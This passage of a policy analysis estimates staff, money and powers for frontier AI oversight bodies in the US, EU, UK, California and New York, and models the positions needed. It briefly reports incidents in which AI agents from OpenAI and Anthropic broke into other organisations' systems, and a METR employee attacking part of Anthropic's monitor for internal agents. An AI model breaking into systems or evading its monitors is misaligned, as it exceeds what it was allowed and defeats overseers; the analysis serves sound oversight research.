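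According to Transformer, Commerce formally made the decision, but several people close to the president fought over it, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and former AI adviser David Sacks. Kessler, the head of BIS, also took part in the early discussions of Mythos. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. The process Transformer describes had little in common with an ordinary licence review, which has fixed stages and appeals.

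CAISI's tests seem to have made little difference. The centre apparently tested the model only days before it went offline. Fall, then its director, reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do and held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials. Officials can learn from a good test that a model is dangerous, but they still have to decide how much danger justifies withdrawing it. The administration had not published a threshold for that.

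*Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку* (Sizov, 2026), a Ukrainian article that draws on TechCrunch, reports that the department lifted the restrictions at the end of June, after Lutnick said he was satisfied with Anthropic's security plans. The government therefore withdrew the models on its own judgement and restored them at least partly because of the company's promises. It also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before allowing its release. In July the White House started Gold Eagle, a programme in which federal agencies coordinate the repair of security flaws. Sizov notes that CAISI was not among the agencies named.

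BIS received no new staff for any of this. Its 2027 budget request, which went to Congress before the June decision, includes no one to evaluate AI models. If BIS restricts models again, it will need CAISI or the NSA to test them, or else rely on the developer.

### The EU AI Office

The European Commission's AI Office has the strongest legal powers of any body that oversees frontier AI. The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, and its rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, have applied since August 2025. The Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, so for the first year it could ask developers for information but not compel them to provide it.

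Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes the powers in the order in which the Office would probably use them:

- It can require a developer to hand over technical documents, summaries of training data and reports on the model.
- If these are not enough, or if its scientific panel warns of a serious risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint outside experts. The developer has to give access, which can include source code.
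- It can order a developer to comply with the law or reduce a risk, and in extreme cases to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
- It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would be more than €9 billion. Before ordering changes, the Office can open a formal dialogue with the developer and make any resulting promises legally binding. This saves staff time by avoiding a long investigation, but someone then has to check that the developer keeps the promises.

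#### What developers report

Most of the information still comes from the companies. Under the AI Act, the developer of a model that poses "systemic" risks has to test the model, assess and reduce its risks, protect it against theft, and report serious incidents to the Office. Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. By September 2025, 27 companies had signed it, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic but not Meta.

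The Commission says it will place more trust in companies that have signed the code and send more information requests to those that have not. This is a sensible use of scarce staff if companies that sign tend to behave more safely. But a company that carefully follows its own risk assessment may look the same on paper as one that merely writes a reassuring assessment. The Office can tell them apart only by testing some signatories' models.

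#### A growing mandate

The Office's mandate grew just before its powers took effect. A package of amendments called the AI Omnibus made it responsible for AI inside very large online platforms and search engines, and for AI systems whose provider also built the underlying model, such as a company's chatbot running on its own model. National authorities would otherwise have supervised these systems. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, describes the change as further centralisation. The package also banned AI that produces sexual images of people without their consent, effective 2 December 2026.

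The amendments also postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. But national authorities do most of the work on those rules, so the delay frees little time at the Office. Many of those authorities were not ready either. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, the Commission had listed contact points for only eight of the 27 member states.

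#### Staff

Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told the European Parliament in 2026 that the Commission's AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). The rest of the Office has other jobs, so the total is a poor measure of enforcement staffing. The safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance together employ 71 people, and the Commission expects to add about 40 positions to them during 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. Platform fees under the Digital Services Act pay for about twice as many staff as the two units employ.

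The Office has found it hard to fill its posts. In autumn 2025 it had more than 125 staff and planned to hire another 35 by the end of the year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. That would have brought the total to about 160, but Virkkunen later put it at a little over 140.

The article gives several reasons. Advertised salaries ran from about $55,000 to $120,000, while technical staff at the leading developers can earn more than a million. Recruitment takes months, and some candidates take other jobs while they wait. Staff must be EU citizens, and there is pressure to balance nationalities. Applications for the post of chief scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but the post was still empty the following autumn. Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, now holds it. A panel of 60 independent experts has also begun to meet.

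The panel adds to the Office's technical capacity because its members can carry out evaluations. However, an outside expert with a university job is less available than an employee, and officials still have to commission the work and defend the result if the developer goes to court.

Under the Digital Services Act, the European Commission opened its first proceedings against a platform within months of the rules taking effect but imposed no fine in the first year. If the AI Office works at the same speed, it will not impose a fine before late 2027.

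### The UK AI Security Institute

UK AISI has no power to demand access to a model, delay a release or fine anyone, but it has more people working on frontier models than the other bodies. The government founded it in 2023 with £100 million. Transformer put its funding at almost six times CAISI's $15 million, and the Associated Press put it at about eight times CAISI's $10 million, which suggests a current budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million a year. In August 2025 UK AISI had about 250 staff, about 90 of them technical.

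The UK AI Security Institute grew faster than the EU AI Office partly because its founders freed it from many civil service rules. It can pay more than most government departments and hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs. Several senior staff came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI.

The institute reported in December 2025 that it had tested more than 30 models in two years, or about 15 a year. With 90 technical staff, that is six people for each model tested in a year, but the same people also develop the tests and do research. In July 2026 it tested Kimi K3 with CAISI and found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. Anyone can download Kimi K3, so the testers did not need Moonshot's cooperation.

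Test results for American models mostly appear in the developers' publications. According to Transformer, the safety reports for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. This is weak evidence that the British tests are more thorough, because developers decide what goes into their reports and CAISI may have given its findings only to officials.

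UK AISI therefore verifies more for itself than any other body, but it can verify only what developers let it see. It cannot check what they leave out of their safety reports, insist on more time, or make them fix a weakness. The arrangement works as long as developers want the testing, which gives them free help from skilled testers in finding flaws before criminals do, and a good relationship with a government. But a developer under pressure to release a model quickly has less reason to wait for testing.

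### State laws that require reports

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties apply to those that also have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and then follow it. With each new frontier model, they must publish a report that summarizes their risk assessments and describes the role of any outside testers.

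The state's Office of Emergency Services, which normally deals with wildfires and earthquakes, receives two kinds of report. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, such as an injury caused by loss of control over a model, but must tell the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Large developers also send summaries, normally every three months, of the risks from models they use internally. If eight companies qualified, a few people could read the resulting 32 summaries a year, but checking their accuracy would take many more.

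The state does not test models, and the law does not require an independent audit. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, such as publishing a false statement or departing from the company's own framework. Each company writes its own framework, so it can comply by setting a low standard and meeting it. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company with the full duties, compared with the EU's ceiling of 3%.

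SB 53 protects employees who report serious dangers, which provides one source of information that does not depend on the company's management. As with crash reports on automated cars, a second source discourages companies from leaving things out. Beginning in 2027, the emergency office must also publish an annual summary of the incidents reported to it, without naming the companies.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that the choices California makes in carrying out SB 53 will affect AI governance well beyond the state. One of those choices is how many people to assign to the work. The law does not set a staffing level or appropriate money for reading the reports submitted under it.

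New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025 on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Unlike California, New York is creating a dedicated office, in its Department of Financial Services. The law does not set the office's size, but the department has experience with industry funding, since it covers most of its costs by charging the banks and insurers it supervises.

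### Staff, money and powers compared

The headcounts below include research and support staff at CAISI and UK AISI, but only the 71 people in the two enforcement units at the EU AI Office. The EU funding figure is the amount reported for setting up the Office, not an annual budget. Despite the differences in counting, BIS's licensing and rule-writing unit alone, with 218 positions, is larger than CAISI and the two EU units combined.

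| Body | Power over developers | Money | Staff | What it checks itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | None, only voluntary agreements | About $15 million in fiscal 2026, probably about $10 million a year since October | Estimated 30 to 80 | Models that developers submit, and Chinese models anyone can download |
| Treasury, NSA and CISA, under the June 2026 order | None over releases | No public figure for this task | No public figure for this task | Hacking ability of submitted models, in secret |
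| BIS | Can restrict exports, which took two models off the market in June 2026 | $235 million in fiscal 2026 for all its duties | 585 positions in 2024, and none for testing models in its 2027 request | Nothing, so it depends on other agencies' tests |
| EU AI Office | Can demand documents and access, restrict or withdraw a model, and fine up to 3% of turnover | €46.5 million to set it up | Over 140, of whom 71 enforce the rules, with about 40 posts to come in 2027 | Documents, and models where the documents are not enough |
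| UK AISI | None | Roughly $80 million to $90 million a year | About 250 in August 2025, of whom about 90 were technical | Models that developers submit, and models anyone can download |
| California's emergency office and attorney general | Fines of up to $1 million per violation | None in the law itself | No number in the law | No models, only reports and complaints |
| New York's new office, from January 2027 | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million | No amount in the law | No number in the law | No models, only reports |

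## Does the record of other regulators carry over to AI

Most of the evidence on overstretched regulators comes from agencies that license exports, review drugs or inspect factories. The bodies that oversee frontier AI are too new to have much of a record, so anyone who expects them to go the same way is arguing by analogy:

1. When a regulator's mandate outgrows its staff, it delays decisions, concentrates on a few large cases and relies on company reports.
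2. The capacity gap causes this behaviour, rather than something peculiar to each agency.
3. Frontier AI oversight has such a gap.
4. Frontier AI oversight will therefore show the same three results.

The evidence supports a weaker version of this argument. Overloaded regulators tend to delay their work and do it less thoroughly, but a lack of staff is only one cause. In AI oversight, a lack of staff will probably lead to shallow examinations more often than to delays.

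### Do overloaded regulators behave alike?

The best-known cases are a biased sample. Investigators looked closely at the FAA because two aircraft crashed, and few people study an agency where nothing went wrong. Black's *Learning from Regulatory Disasters* defines regulatory disasters as catastrophes caused at least partly by failures in the regulatory system, so a study of them can include only regulators that failed. A chapter by Carrigan and Coglianese, summarised in The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Breakdown in the United States*, argues that critics and lawmakers also tend to blame regulation first after a disaster, whether or not it was at fault. Another chapter in the same book found little sign that American rule-making is broken in general.

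The record is also biased in the other direction, because a regulator with almost no staff leaves few cases to study. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026), a global review of misinformation laws, warns that enforcement may be most visible in countries with strong administrations.

Agencies that researchers did not choose for their failures are better evidence. Knill and colleagues selected 16 national bodies in five European countries because they handled the largest share of environmental or social policy, and conducted 140 interviews. Seven of the bodies showed little triage, five a medium amount and four a great deal. Resources had largely kept up with new tasks at the seven with little triage, though two of these, both Irish, sometimes waited two or three years for the extra resources. The five with a medium amount mostly delayed work or did it less thoroughly.

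The other four neglected parts of their core mandate. England's Environment Agency, for example, decided to spend less effort on low-risk incidents and more on regulation that companies pay for. One officer said nobody would inspect a site "unless there were dead fish floating everywhere". A growing mandate therefore does not always produce a capacity gap, but agencies with such a gap do cut back.

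*Wearing out the Watchdog* (Bonsall, Holzman and Miller, 2024) measures how case backlogs affect enforcement at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets. It compares offices with many open cases to offices with few, using data on all the investigations the SEC had closed since 2000, including those it never announced. According to the researchers' summary, *The Impact of SEC Case Backlog on Investigations* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021), a one-standard-deviation rise in an office's backlog made it 10.4% less likely to investigate a company that had corrected its accounts. A similar rise made an investigation 19.4% less likely to end in enforcement action. Busy offices also took longer and imposed smaller penalties.

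Busy SEC offices kept opening cases about wrongly recorded revenue and heavy share sales by executives, two of the agency's stated priorities. But they opened fewer cases about the accounting corrections that had cost shareholders the most, which were also a priority and took the longest to investigate. These results don't support the idea that overloaded regulators turn to the largest cases. BIS's enforcement figures look different because one large settlement can account for most of a year's fines, even if agents drop many other cases.

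This suggests that an overloaded AI regulator is most likely to neglect its slowest work. Checking whether a developer has published a required document takes minutes, while finding out whether a model can help someone build a weapon takes specialists weeks. The regulator could open many quick cases and still know very little about the most dangerous models.

### Is the shortage of staff the cause?

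The SEC study compared offices that apply the same laws under the same national leadership, so national policy cannot easily explain the differences between them. The natural experiment at the EPA, where inspections fell in the regions that received extra work, has a similar advantage. Both studies suggest that overload itself has an effect, although a wave of fraud in one region could both raise an SEC office's backlog and change its cases.

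Other evidence points to causes that more hiring would not remove:

- **Leaders' decisions.** Political holds and personal sign-off slowed licensing at BIS, and the bureau stopped adding companies to the Entity List while staff were reportedly still proposing names.
- **Poor information.** Doubling the inspection rate in Gujarat barely improved compliance. In an earlier version of that study, Duflo and colleagues estimated that the average extra visit imposed only about half the cost on a plant that an ordinary one did, because random visits were less likely to reach extreme polluters.
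- **Complicated laws.** Steffen Hurka and Yves Steinebach argue that longer, more detailed EU climate laws fail in practice regardless of a country's administrative capacity, according to The Loop's *Articles by Yves Steinebach*.
- **Conflicting goals.** A Cato Institute review describes Carrigan's data on 144 US federal agencies and 1,062 programmes. Regulators that also had other purposes scored 32% lower on average than other regulators in the government's own programme ratings.

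The last two may matter a good deal for AI. The EU AI Act is long and technical, and CAISI is supposed to test American models for dangers while also promoting American AI and opposing foreign rules that burden it. Carrigan's comparison cannot show that mixed goals caused the low scores, since agencies with several purposes may have harder jobs. But it is another reason to expect trouble at CAISI, even if Congress doubled its budget.

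Staff shortages and politics also affect each other. Knill and colleagues report in their book's conclusion that Danish policymakers have to assess whether a new environmental rule is feasible before they adopt it, so new tasks rarely arrive without more resources. CAISI has no such protection. No law defines its duties, so Congress can hardly hold anyone responsible for neglecting them, and CAISI's budget depends on a short passage in a spending agreement. UK AISI has had steadier support, which should mean less triage there.

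*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) distinguishes oversight capacity, the ability to understand and control a process, from the oversight an organisation achieves. The paper is about supervising AI systems that do research, but the distinction fits government too. According to Transformer, CAISI's tests of Anthropic's model had little influence on the government's decision to withdraw it. Ten more evaluators would probably not have changed that, because a staff shortage can explain why an office did not test a model but not why officials ignored a completed test.

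### Do a few developers need many overseers?

BIS handles tens of thousands of licence applications a year, while only a handful of companies build frontier models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that international governance can focus on the five to ten largest companies because frontier training needs huge, visible and expensive infrastructure. On this view, a small office focused on those companies could cover most of the risk.

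A regulator's workload depends on how complicated each product is and how closely the regulator examines it, so supervising a few companies can still take a large staff. The FAA oversees only a few makers of large airliners, but it would need thousands more employees to do the work it delegates to them.

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared auditing in nine industries, including aviation, accounting and medical software. Governments did more of the auditing themselves where a few firms dominated the market and where failures could seriously harm outsiders. Concentrated markets therefore tended to have larger public audit teams. The paper did not test which arrangement works best, but its comparison is evidence against the idea that a market with few companies doesn't need a regulator. Stein and colleagues expected that collecting evidence on a single AI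 threat could take up to a dozen auditors.

Regulators may also have to oversee more companies. The case for focusing on a few developers assumes that progress will keep depending mainly on computing power. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) considers what happens if large training runs stop being the main source of new abilities. Regulators would then find it harder to see where the risks come from. Openly available models already add to the number of companies involved, because others can download and modify them without the original developer's involvement. Regulators must also examine AI agents, which take actions on a user's behalf, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds that expertise in them is especially scarce among regulators.

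#### Whether AI can do the testing

AI tools could shrink the capacity gap by running many of the tests. Suppose an institute spends 1,000 staff hours on each model, 800 of them setting up and running tests and 200 interpreting the results. If AI tools cut the 800 hours to 80, the total falls to 280, and the same staff could examine 53 models a year instead of 15.

A gain that large would be a serious objection to any prediction that frontier AI oversight must remain understaffed. But judging results would then take up 71% of the hours, so the office would depend even more on its most experienced people. Developers can also use the same tools to release models faster, and each new ability needs a new test, so the extra models and tests could use up the hours saved.

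Government adopts AI tools slowly. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that overseeing AI will probably require using it boldly, and that relying on government to do so is risky. A shortage of secure computing power for classified work delays federal AI projects, according to *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a brief from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports President Trump's agenda.

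#### Whether government can hire the experts

The same brief lists a 2025 salary limit of $195,200 for most federal employees and $250,600 for the small number of top officials. It puts the median pay of software engineers in the AI industry above $500,000. Candidates from industry may also have to sell most of their shares in technology companies. The EU AI Office competes for staff with companies and with national authorities in EU member states, which are hiring for the same law.

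Salaries explain slow hiring under ordinary civil service rules, but they do not show that governments cannot hire at all. More than 35,000 people expressed interest in the first month of the US Tech Force, a federal programme that plans to take on cohorts of 1,000 technologists for one or two years. Even *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, which is sceptical of government regulators, concedes that the British and American institutes, by most accounts, hired able experts. The UK had to exempt its institute from many civil service rules to do so, and most regulators have no such exemption.

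### Aviation, drugs and nuclear power as models

Many writers look to the record of other regulators for designs to copy. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews work that treats the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the FAA as possible blueprints for AI oversight, and finds that work quite optimistic. *Certified Safe* (2024) makes a case for approval regulation, under which a developer would need permission before releasing a model, as a drug company does. It also sets out steps governments should pursue before applying such a regime to frontier models.

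The FDA cleared its backlog of drug applications after Congress let it hire, but drugs it approved just before a deadline later turned out riskier than others. An AI regulator with the power to approve models but too few staff would either hold up releases or approve models it had barely examined. Developers would press for quick approval, and officials who could not test the models themselves would have little basis for refusing.

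Critics of a large regulator worry about this kind of influence. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* warns that rules meant to limit frontier development to a few companies could help those companies keep out competitors and capture the regulator. The SEC study partly supports this worry, because busy offices were less likely to investigate companies that had recently lobbied the government. The study also suggests that understaffing can make capture worse. A regulator that cannot do its own tests has to take the word of the companies it supervises, as the FAA did with Boeing.

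Relying on industry worked in nuclear power. American operators supervise each other through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which has close links to the industry's mutual insurer. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes this as unusually effective self-regulation. Federal officials can revoke a plant's licence, and scholars argue that the constant threat of stricter regulation keeps the system going.

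Companies that oversee frontier AI through their own safety reports face threats that vary by jurisdiction. The EU can withdraw a model from the market, but California can only fine the company. The June withdrawal of Anthropic's models showed that the US government can also make a serious threat, but developers cannot know what would trigger it because there is no published standard.

Current AI oversight is also closer to American car safety regulation than to drug approval, because developers mostly decide for themselves when to release a model. Exporters with applications pending at BIS complain to Congress, but a developer has no reason to complain when nobody has tested its model.

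### Predictions that can be checked

The EU AI Office's early enforcement is some evidence against a simple prediction of delay. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, and it sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that some developers of the most advanced models had received questions on safety and security, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission also sent questions on copyright to more than 30 companies, including some that had not published the required summary of their training data.

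This split fits the pattern at the SEC, where busy offices kept doing the quicker work. Virkkunen gave an innocent explanation, saying that not every developer needed the safety questions because the Commission had been in close contact with some of them for months.

The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic followed two incidents in which their AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, the Office considered the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. It still asked the same companies for more information, though it can now fine them for incomplete or misleading answers.

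These are the signs that would show whether AI oversight is following other regulators. The thresholds are rough judgements.

| What to count | When to check | Expected if the argument holds | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government tests that are unfinished when a developer releases the model | 31 December 2027 | At least one developer or official discloses a case | Unknown, because the tests are secret |
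| Models that the EU AI Office has evaluated itself or through appointed experts | 2 August 2027 | Two at most | No public sign of any, but the first information requests went out quickly |
| 2027 safety reports under California's law that name a government body which repeated one of the developer's tests | 31 January 2028 | Fewer than half | No agency publishes this share |
| Developers that the EU has fined over safety duties, and the size of the fines | 2 August 2028 | Three developers at most, none fined more than 1% of turnover | No public fines |
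| New posts filled in the EU AI Office's two enforcement units | 31 December 2027 | Fewer than 30 of about 40 | In the previous hiring drive, the whole Office grew by roughly 15 people instead of 35 |
| CAISI directors who complete a year in the job | 31 December 2027 | None | Two left in 2026, and the post was vacant in November |

The staffing predictions have already come true for 2026. But the White House removed one of CAISI's two directors, so low pay alone cannot explain the turnover there.

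AI regulators also rely on company reports, but this is weak evidence for the argument because the laws require it. In California, even a large staff would start from what companies wrote. The number of reports someone checks would be better evidence, and California's emergency office could publish it alongside the annual summary of incidents it must produce from 2027.

The predictions about missed review windows and enforcement cases are still open. As Christoph points out, the EU took two years to impose its first fine under the Digital Services Act, with a larger and more experienced team than the AI Office has. An early absence of fines would therefore be weak evidence about staffing. The AI Act itself will also slow the first cases. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement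 Phase Begins* (2026). Lawyers also dispute whether the Act covers the agent incidents at all, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

The number of EU evaluations is a better test, because the Office chooses when to start one and an evaluation takes much more staff time than a letter. If the Office completed five or more by August 2027 with about its present staff, the capacity gap would matter less than the record of other regulators suggests.

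A budget increase at CAISI would help show whether staff shortages or politics explain why it has published nothing about American models. If Congress provides the $27 million that the administration requested for fiscal 2027 and CAISI has hired more evaluators by 30 September 2027, but still publishes nothing about those models, staff shortages will no longer be a good explanation.

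## How many staff frontier AI oversight would need

The administration's $27 million request for CAISI would pay for roughly 59 people. Whether that is enough depends on the mandate, because testing models that developers volunteer takes far fewer people than licensing models. Published estimates of the staff needed range from about 60 to more than 200, partly because they cover different duties.

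### Published estimates

IFP made the most detailed estimate by pricing CAISI's tasks in groups. Each year, bringing AI experts into government would cost $3.5 million, developing tests and standards $24.6 million, monitoring new models and running the tests $13.7 million, and sharing the findings $10.2 million, for a total of $52 million. Support staff, overheads, contracts and computing would bring that to as much as $84 million. A limited version, which would run basic tests and write baseline standards but skip many secondary tasks, would cost $26 million.

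These budgets imply headcounts. IFP starts with a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington, and multiplies it by 1.8 to cover the other costs of employing someone at NIST. It adds 10% for further overheads, then 10% of the result for contracts and 8% for computing:

$$\$350{,}000 \times 1.10 \times 1.18 \approx \$454{,}000 \text{ per person}$$

| Funding for CAISI | Dollars a year | People it would pay for |
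|---|---|---|
| Regular appropriation, fiscal 2024 to 2026 | $10 million | 22 |
| Limit in the House bill | $20 million | 44 |
| IFP, limited version | $26 million | 57 |
| Administration's request for 2027 | $27 million | 59 |
| IFP, full version | $84 million | 185 |
| Representative Jay Obernolte's estimate | about $100 million | 220 |

The figure of 185 is slightly high by IFP's own rules. The four groups of tasks account for about 149 people, and IFP allows one support employee for every six to ten technical ones. That adds 15 to 25 people, for a total of 163 to 173. The phrase "up to" probably explains the difference.

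IFP asked people at leading evaluation organisations how many staff the work takes and compared the answers with UK AISI. They may overestimate how much testing a government needs because they test models for a living, but few others know how long testing takes.

Obernolte, a California Republican, wrote the House bill that would give CAISI a legal basis and $20 million a year. He thinks CAISI needs "closer to $100 million a year", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. He proposed that sum in committee, then withdrew the proposal and conceded that nobody could yet tell exactly what CAISI would need.

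*Getting serious about AI rules* (Voss, 2024) called for more than 200 people by the end of 2025 in the two AI Office units that enforce the AI Act. Those units have 71 people today. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the act, pointed out that the UK institute had over 150 staff and no law to enforce, and that the Commission had promised 200 for the Digital Services Act. The think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, but Christoph, who reports the figure, does not give the calculation behind it.

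Another body's headcount reflects its own mandate, so it is an imperfect guide to how many staff frontier AI oversight would need. Many of the UK institute's staff do research, which a regulator might leave to others. The Digital Services Act team supervises platforms, which do not come out in new versions every few months as frontier AI models do.

### A model built from tasks

The first half of the capacity-gap formula turns a mandate into staff time. Counted in days instead of hours, it also gives the number of positions that AI oversight needs:

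$$S = \frac{\sum_i n_i d_i}{D} \times \frac{1+u}{1-v}$$

*S* is the number of funded positions, *n* the number of cases of each type in a year, *d* the person-days one case takes, and *D* the days a person works in a year. The second fraction adds *u* support staff for each person doing casework and allows for a share *v* of positions being vacant.

Three of these values can stay the same throughout. The 200-day working year and the 10% vacancy rate are assumptions, though the vacancy rate is close to the 9% at BIS in 2024. The ratio of one support employee for every eight others is the middle of IFP's range. With these values, the second fraction is 1.25, and every 160 person-days of casework needs one funded position.

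#### How long a case takes

The best evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR employees worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. Over eleven five-day weeks, their work comes to about 137 person-days.

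Those eleven weeks went into estimating only how much AI was speeding up research at one company, Anthropic. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but this was a rough estimate, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analysed the benchmark. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

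A narrow check takes much less staff time. According to METR, one of its employees spent three weeks (15 person-days) attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents.

Both figures are probably too low for a regulator, because Anthropic had invited METR in, and a company facing a fine would answer more slowly and through lawyers. The figures also leave out the years METR spent developing its methods. A high estimate comes from UK AISI, which has six technical employees for each model it tests in a year, or 1,200 person-days per model.

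#### How many cases there are

*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) counts roughly five frontier developers, a number that may already be low. METR's pilot assessment earlier in the year covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (Axios, 2026) reports CAISI agreements that add Microsoft and xAI, for a total of six.

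OpenAI had GPT-5.6 ready for METR to evaluate by June 2026, soon after releasing GPT-5.5. If each of the five developers releases four major models a year, which fits this pace, there would be 20 to assess. CAISI published three assessments of Chinese models in roughly half a year, so the estimate includes six more a year, for a total of 26.

### Staff for testing and advice

A body with the narrowest mandate tests models, builds the tests, and advises the government and industry. It has no power over developers. This is close to what CAISI and UK AISI do now.

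| Task | Cases a year | Person-days each | Person-days a year | Basis for the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test a model in four risk areas | 26 | 120 | 3,120 | Assumed: 30 per area, twice METR's three-week check |
| Build and replace tests | 4 areas | 1,200 | 4,800 | Assumed: six people per area |
| Write standards and advise | 1 team | 2,000 | 2,000 | Assumed: ten people |
| Total | | | 9,920 | |

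The four areas are cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control over the model, and the strength of the developer's safeguards. At 160 person-days per position, the total comes to 62 positions. That is close to IFP's limited version and to the 59 people the administration's request would fund.

A CAISI with $10 million a year could afford 22 people, about 20 of them in non-support roles. Testing 26 models at this depth would occupy 16 of them, leaving about four for everything else. The office could keep testing at that level for a while, but its tests would go out of date.

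Sources disagree about how quickly AI tests would go out of date. IFP expects that good tests "can run for many years before needing major updates", so engineers could build them first and then move on to running them. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) suggests they would go out of date sooner. Most of the tasks in METR's original measure of AI ability took people eight hours or less, and stronger models have to be tested on longer ones.

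Longer tasks take more work to prepare because evaluators need to know how long a skilled person takes to finish them. If a test has 100 tasks and three people try each one, eight-hour tasks take 2,400 hours, or a year and a half of one person's work. With 40-hour tasks, the same test takes seven and a half years. Contractors can do most of this work, so it may appear in the contracts budget instead of the headcount, but staff still have to design the tasks and check the results.

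### Staff for checking companies against their own rules

A second mandate adds legal duties for developers and a regulator that checks compliance. The EU AI Office already has this mandate, and California and New York have chosen a lighter version.

METR tried out the central task when it checked the part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report on AI that automates AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its mid-July models had been low, but concludes that those models had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. The reviewers used a private version of the report and a large amount of internal data, so an official with only the published text could not have done the same check.

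METR did this work as part of its 11-week assessment, so 137 person-days is a reasonable starting figure for examining one risk area at one developer in depth. The table assumes one such examination per area each year and a three-week review six months later, because Anthropic published risk reports in February and August.

| Added task | Cases a year | Person-days each | Person-days a year | Basis for the time |
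|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examine one risk area at one developer in depth | 20 | 137.5 | 2,750 | METR's 11-week assessment |
| Review the area again after six months | 20 | 15 | 300 | METR's three-week check |
| Check documents from other companies | 30 | 10 | 300 | Assumed |
| Investigate a serious incident | 12 | 50 | 600 | Assumed |
| Keep an enforcement case moving | 4 | 1,000 | 4,000 | Assumed: five people per case |
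| Total added | | | 7,950 | |

The 30 other companies correspond to the more than 30 that received the EU's copyright questions. Five people per enforcement case is fewer than the roughly seven fee-funded staff the Commission had per Digital Services Act proceeding in 2025, though those staff also do other work.

Adding these tasks to the first mandate brings the total to 17,870 person-days, or 112 positions. Half of the added work is enforcement. A regulator that examined companies without ever taking one to court would need only 87 positions, but developers would soon notice the lack of enforcement.

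The EU AI Office's two enforcement units will have about 111 people if the Commission fills the 40 posts it plans for 2027. That is close to the model's estimate of 112, though partly by luck, because the units divide the work differently and can call on a panel of outside experts. The match still suggests that the planned staffing is in the right range for the present mandate, if tests take no longer than in the model. The extra AI systems that the AI Omnibus assigned to the Office would raise the number needed towards Pour Demain's figure of 160.

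Work of this kind grows with the number of companies more than with the number of models. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR assessed the AI agents that four developers used internally over one month. It organised the work by company so that it could repeat the assessment periodically, whatever the companies released. Each developer could withdraw without an announcement, and METR admits that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central. A regulator with legal powers would not have to let developers withdraw unannounced, but it would spend time on disputes that METR avoids.

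### Staff for licensing, with evaluators inside the labs

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a much broader mandate in November 2026. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined legislation that would affect his own company and its rivals. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes the provisions that matter for staffing:
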